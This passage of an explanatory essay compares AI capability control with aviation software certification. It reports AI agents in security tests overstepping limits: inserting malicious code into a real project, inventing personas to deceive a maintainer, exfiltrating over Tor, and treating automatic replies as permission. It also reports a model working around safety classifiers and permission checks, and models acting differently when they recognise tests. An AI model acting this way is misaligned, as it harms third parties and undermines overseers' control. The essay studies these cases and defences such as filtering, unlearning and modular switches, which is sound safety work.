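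AISI had its own accident later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) concerns 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access to download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

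AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs and says they were more extensive and severe than it had anticipated. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, but similar actions occurred in runs with correct instructions. The test's score would not have revealed these actions because it depends on whether the agent reaches its target.

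GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one of its 35 runs. If its true rate is one such run in 35, a tester who ran it ten times would have had a 75% chance of seeing none of these actions.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a third case. Irregular had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access, and the models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack.

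### New abilities and new uses

Most of this involved models using known abilities in ways nobody had requested. The testers already knew that these models could break into computers, because they were measuring that ability, and writing a persuasive message is an ordinary task for a language model. OpenAI notes that AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks. Irregular's test reached a website through a connection that shouldn't have been there, which required no new skill. The cooperation between the agents that attacked Hugging Face comes closer to a new capability.

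A model can also show more ability in a test than the task requires. OpenAI reports that Astra found two unknown flaws during a test on known ones, but it used that extra ability to do the task.

The distinction hardly matters for the horn, because if the code contains the word "service", the horn sounds whenever the input is on. But a model can have an ability for months without using it in a way anyone objects to, so a developer must find out when the model uses an ability as well as whether it has it.

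Once someone has seen an unrequested use, testers can measure how often it occurs. After the July incident, AISI built simulations in which a model could attack software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's filters against cyber attacks switched off, Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI made the limits in the instructions clearer.

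Like any zero result, GPT-5.5's does not prove that the true rate is zero. If it came from 50 runs, for example, the true rate could be as high as 6%, about the same as Sol's. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI mentions this limitation for these simulations, and OpenAI mentions it for its own tests of Astra's behaviour.

AISI knew what to simulate because it had seen an earlier model do something similar. It says that finding failures no previous model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

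### When an absence claim is good enough

People often make decisions without proof of absence. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall, but they can build it to carry several times the expected load and inspect it regularly. Similarly, if a model fails at tasks far easier than a dangerous one, even with the best elicitation available, developers could release it and test again before its successors are likely to gain the dangerous capability.

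Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the longest attack the model can manage would take that person one hour. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, in line with AISI's estimate from February 2026, the model would reach 40 hours in about 25 months. A developer who repeated the tests every three months would have plenty of warning.

This is a reasonable argument, and the statistics at the start of this section don't refute it. They show only that three thousand dangerous answers in a million uses are possible, and a wide margin can make that unlikely. But the margin has to allow for better elicitation as well as better models. If somebody writes a harness that lets the same model manage five-hour attacks, the 25 months immediately drop to 14. The developer would have to repeat the tests after any major improvement in harnesses, even if the model hadn't changed.

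The easier tasks must also be a reliable guide to the harder one. People usually learn to pick a simple lock before a difficult one, but a model may fail at an easy task and succeed at one that people find much harder. The tests must also show how close the model came to succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. Sol's successor then solved it in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Failures recorded without partial scores would have given no warning of this.

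A developer who relies on a margin must also be willing to act when it disappears. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra before confirming that it had critical cyber capabilities, because it could not rule them out. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a capability is absent, which seems right when the possible harm is severe and the evidence changes from month to month.

With these precautions, an absence claim can be good enough for a particular danger and set-up, for a limited time. But developers can measure a margin only for dangers they have thought of. The oven's maker could test the door every three months for years, with a wide margin on the half-second limit, and never press Start and Clock together.

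## Is an unrequested capability a defect, and what should be done with it?

If somebody presses Start and Clock together and discovers the routine, the oven's maker has to decide what to do about it, and DO-178C lists a few options. People who build AI models disagree about an earlier question, whether a newly discovered ability means that anything has gone wrong.

### Did anyone intend it?

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which took over AISI's simulated company network, is a good example of a model with an unrequested capability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This probably means that nobody set out to teach it to attack computers. The model almost certainly read about security, since ordinary code and the discussions around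 it are full of security bugs.

Anthropic learned how good Mythos Preview was by testing it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine these into a complete attack.

OpenAI, by contrast, says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the model as a coding agent for long tasks that involve research and tools. On this view, customers are buying a general capability, and a model that can find the bugs in any program can also find the bugs an attacker needs.

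A developer may also foresee a skill without asking for it. When OpenAI released the previous Codex model, it wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability.

Both sides can be right, because a function can be wanted or expected even if nobody specified it. DO-178C is about what somebody specified. The programmers of the HETE-2 satellite wanted their clock check, but it was not in the specification.

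A general requirement such as "The model shall be good at everything" specifies no particular input or expected result to test. It would also justify harmful abilities, such as breaking into banks, as much as harmless ones, such as writing sonnets, so a reviewer would learn nothing by tracing an ability to it.

An unrequested capability therefore means the record is incomplete, and only an examination can show whether the capability is also a defect. If its effects are acceptable, as innocuity requires, the developer can leave it in place. Releasing a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has examined is a defect in the developer's process, regardless of intent.

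### Sudden or gradual?

Developers can be expected to foresee an ability only if there is some earlier sign of it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right:

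| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The skill in the left-hand column improves steadily, but a tester who sees only the right-hand column would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 show the same effect. In a test with known flaws in the Firefox browser, a model earns half credit for partial control and full credit for a working exploit. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gained at least partial control at almost equal rates, in 87.2% and 90.0% of attempts, but Opus 5 produced a working exploit in only 52.4% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

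This supports Schaeffer and colleagues on where jumps can come from, but it doesn't make the jump harmless, because an attacker needs a working exploit. Developers should track partial success for warning and complete success to gauge the present danger.

The descriptions of Mythos Preview are consistent with both readings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. AISI also saw a step up, but in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. A developer following that trend could have expected a model much better at attacks soon, though perhaps not that Mythos Preview would be the one.

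### Writing the requirement afterwards

An aircraft developer can close some coverage gaps by writing the missing requirement. AI companies publish two kinds of document that look like requirements written late: system cards, which report what a model did in tests before release, and behaviour specifications, which describe how a model should act. Anthropic trains its models towards a specification it calls a constitution. Separate usage policies list what customers may not do.

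A system card can't supply the missing requirement. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 98.0% of its attempts at the Firefox test. If Anthropic turned this result into a requirement that the model shall exploit flaws in Firefox, the model would pass, but nobody would have asked whether it should have this ability. Testers make the same mistake when they take a test's expected result from the code they are testing.

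A requirement written late can still be good if its expected result comes from something other than the model's behaviour. Anthropic decided that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. It reasoned that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

This resembles a derived requirement, and a product can fail a test based on it. When Anthropic tested several models with their safeguards on, Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of the requests about compiled programs.

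In aviation, such a requirement would then go to safety assessors outside the software team. Anthropic both wrote this rule and judged whether it was safe enough, although it had outside testers examine the model.

### Filtering the training data

Aircraft developers delete extraneous code. A dangerous skill in a neural network can't be deleted this way because no line of code contains it, so some researchers try to prevent the network from learning it.

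O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and kept texts related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. In the final phase, a weaker version passed suspicious documents to a second program, which judged their content, and removed only 4.96%.

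The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

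Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text). Earlier methods, which modify a finished model, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary encyclopaedia articles.

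O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect the harder part for an attacker to be obtaining good training texts.

A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt.

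Any loss of wanted skills is hard to measure. The models did no worse on the standard tests, but these may not cover everything the models would have learned from the missing documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the hazardous-biology classifier at 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Filtering also works only if the skill comes from a small, recognisable set of texts. Specialised knowledge of viruses may come from such a set. But if Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into computers came from learning to code, reason and work independently, removing texts about security would leave most of the skill's sources in place. The developers would have to filter out programming too, which is one of the main things their customers pay for.

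### Making a model forget

Unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights so that the model does badly on a chosen subject. It takes far less compute than training a new model, but the knowledge tends to come back.

Shilov and colleagues compared several methods of removing knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They then trained each version on biology again and counted the training steps it needed to predict biology articles as well as a model with nothing removed.

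| Method | Steps until the knowledge returned |
|---|---|
| Unlearning, with a method called RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment as well | 350 |
| Confining biology to weights that are later deleted | 350 |

The model with unlearning relearned biology too quickly to have started from scratch, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. It was as if the oven's maker had taped over the two buttons and left the routine in the program. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes research that similarly concluded that existing unlearning methods in general mostly obscure knowledge.

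The survey also explains why one common method is so easily undone. The method finds weights at which the model does badly on the chosen subject, but even a small change to those weights, of the kind further training makes, restores its performance. Newer methods therefore look for the small change that would restore the most knowledge, adjust the weights to withstand it, and repeat. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a sturdier method but warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee, because its experiments cover only attempts to retrain the model.

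Most unlearning methods need a list of what to forget, so they can't remove an ability nobody has thought of. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead lists what the model should keep and makes it forget everything else. This is the closest equivalent to aviation's rule that code without a requirement must be removed.

It might suit the airline's maintenance assistant, because the airline can list what its mechanics need. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list, and any ability accidentally left off one would be removed too. The airline would also have to check how quickly the removed abilities return after further training.

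### Confining a skill to removable weights

Developers could instead decide before training where in the network a skill will be. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced this approach, and Shilov and colleagues refined it. In their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block of layers for biology. Training then worked like this:

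1. A text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
2. For a text labelled as another subject, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. An unlabelled text can change all the weights.
4. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Some of the unlabelled texts in the third step will be about biology, but once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they also take up most of what the model learns about the subject from those texts.

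The researchers measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, from which they wanted to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish texts, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same texts would have left all of them in the training data. In the Wikipedia model, the method slightly reduced general performance, by as much as cutting the training by 5% or 6% would have.

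Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each skill its own module. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules beside the main part of each layer. If h is the input to the layer, its output is:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

E₁ is the core, which is always on. Each of the other terms is a module, with m set to 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The researchers made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

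Each version's score is the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to predict the same texts equally well. When only half of the training texts had labels, the switched-off skills scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, so GRAM removed more.

A score of 0.60 is far from zero. In an experiment with children's stories, a version without the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" scored 0.61 on such stories, and a model never trained on the category scored 0.65. Both had learned from other stories how sentences and plots work. Roland and colleagues found that this remainder shrinks in larger models, up to the five billion weights they tried. They haven't tested the method on the largest models, or checked whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

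Modules restore part of what the backward trace needs. Each is a definite piece of the network, with a label that records which texts it came from and why it exists. An engineer can switch it off to see what it contributes. But somebody has to choose the labels before training, so an ability nobody thought of will probably end up in the core. A skill that grows out of general programming may end up there too. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate skills that overlap heavily.

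Developers may not want to retrain a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes adding new modules to an existing model, moving the hazardous knowledge into them and removing them before release. A light round of RMU, an unlearning method, then targets what remains in the other weights. RMU's effect lasted only 50 steps in the Wikipedia experiment, so the durability of this last stage needs particular scrutiny.

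### Switching a capability off

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 resemble two versions of an aircraft that share deactivated code, since they are the same model. The public gets Fable, whose safeguards block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can get Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. At the release on 1 September 2026, the reduced restrictions applied to the life sciences, and Anthropic planned to extend them to cybersecurity.

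For a cybersecurity request to Fable, the safeguards work in stages:

1. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activations and flags any exchange that seems to concern cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model examines the flagged exchange. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block it.
3. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests.

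The third stage is useful engineering. As long as the safeguards detect a dangerous request, a weaker model answers it. The safeguards activated throughout Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, whose abilities the company had already measured.

DO-178C is stricter, because it requires the developer to show that nothing can switch on deactivated code by accident. For the horn, an engineer can list everything that could turn on the service input. In an aircraft without the ground-test panel, there may be only one wire to check.

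Nobody can list every wording of a request for help with a cyber attack. Fable's safeguards depend on two trained judges. An engineer could not trace either judge to requirements, so the evidence that they work is statistical. They caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test, but that result applies only to requests similar to those tested. Anthropic calls bypassing the safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and people have bypassed the safeguards of other models.

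The standard is also about accidents, while a safeguard on a public model has to withstand people trying to defeat it. The model itself can also get around a safeguard, whereas a forgotten routine in a warning horn does not bypass the switch that disables it. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of completions.

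Safeguards also block legitimate work. Fable 5.1's safeguards interrupt defenders less often than its predecessor's did, but more often than Opus 5's, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model. OpenAI gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it. If the company can't tell the purpose from the wording, it has to consider who is asking.

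Both companies have therefore restricted access. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that only selected technology and security companies would receive Mythos Preview until better safeguards existed. Fortune (2026) described a combination of safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access and enforcement for GPT-5.3-Codex.

A vetted customer is like the owner of the aircraft with the ground-test panel. Anthropic also tests the version this customer uses, by running its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. These tests measure what the model can do, but the company still has to rely on the customer to use it properly.

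A switch inside the network would be easier to check than a classifier. If the m for GRAM's virology module is 0, an engineer can confirm that the module contributes nothing to the answer, whatever the user writes. This is much closer to the evidence DO-178C requires, though the core may still have learned some virology. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a lock without separate modules, in which a secret key selects a different calculation through the same weights.

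The choice between removing and deactivating a capability matters most when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's classifiers, access checks or older fallback model. The developer can't add these protections to downloaded copies later, so it has to remove or securely lock any dangerous capability before release.
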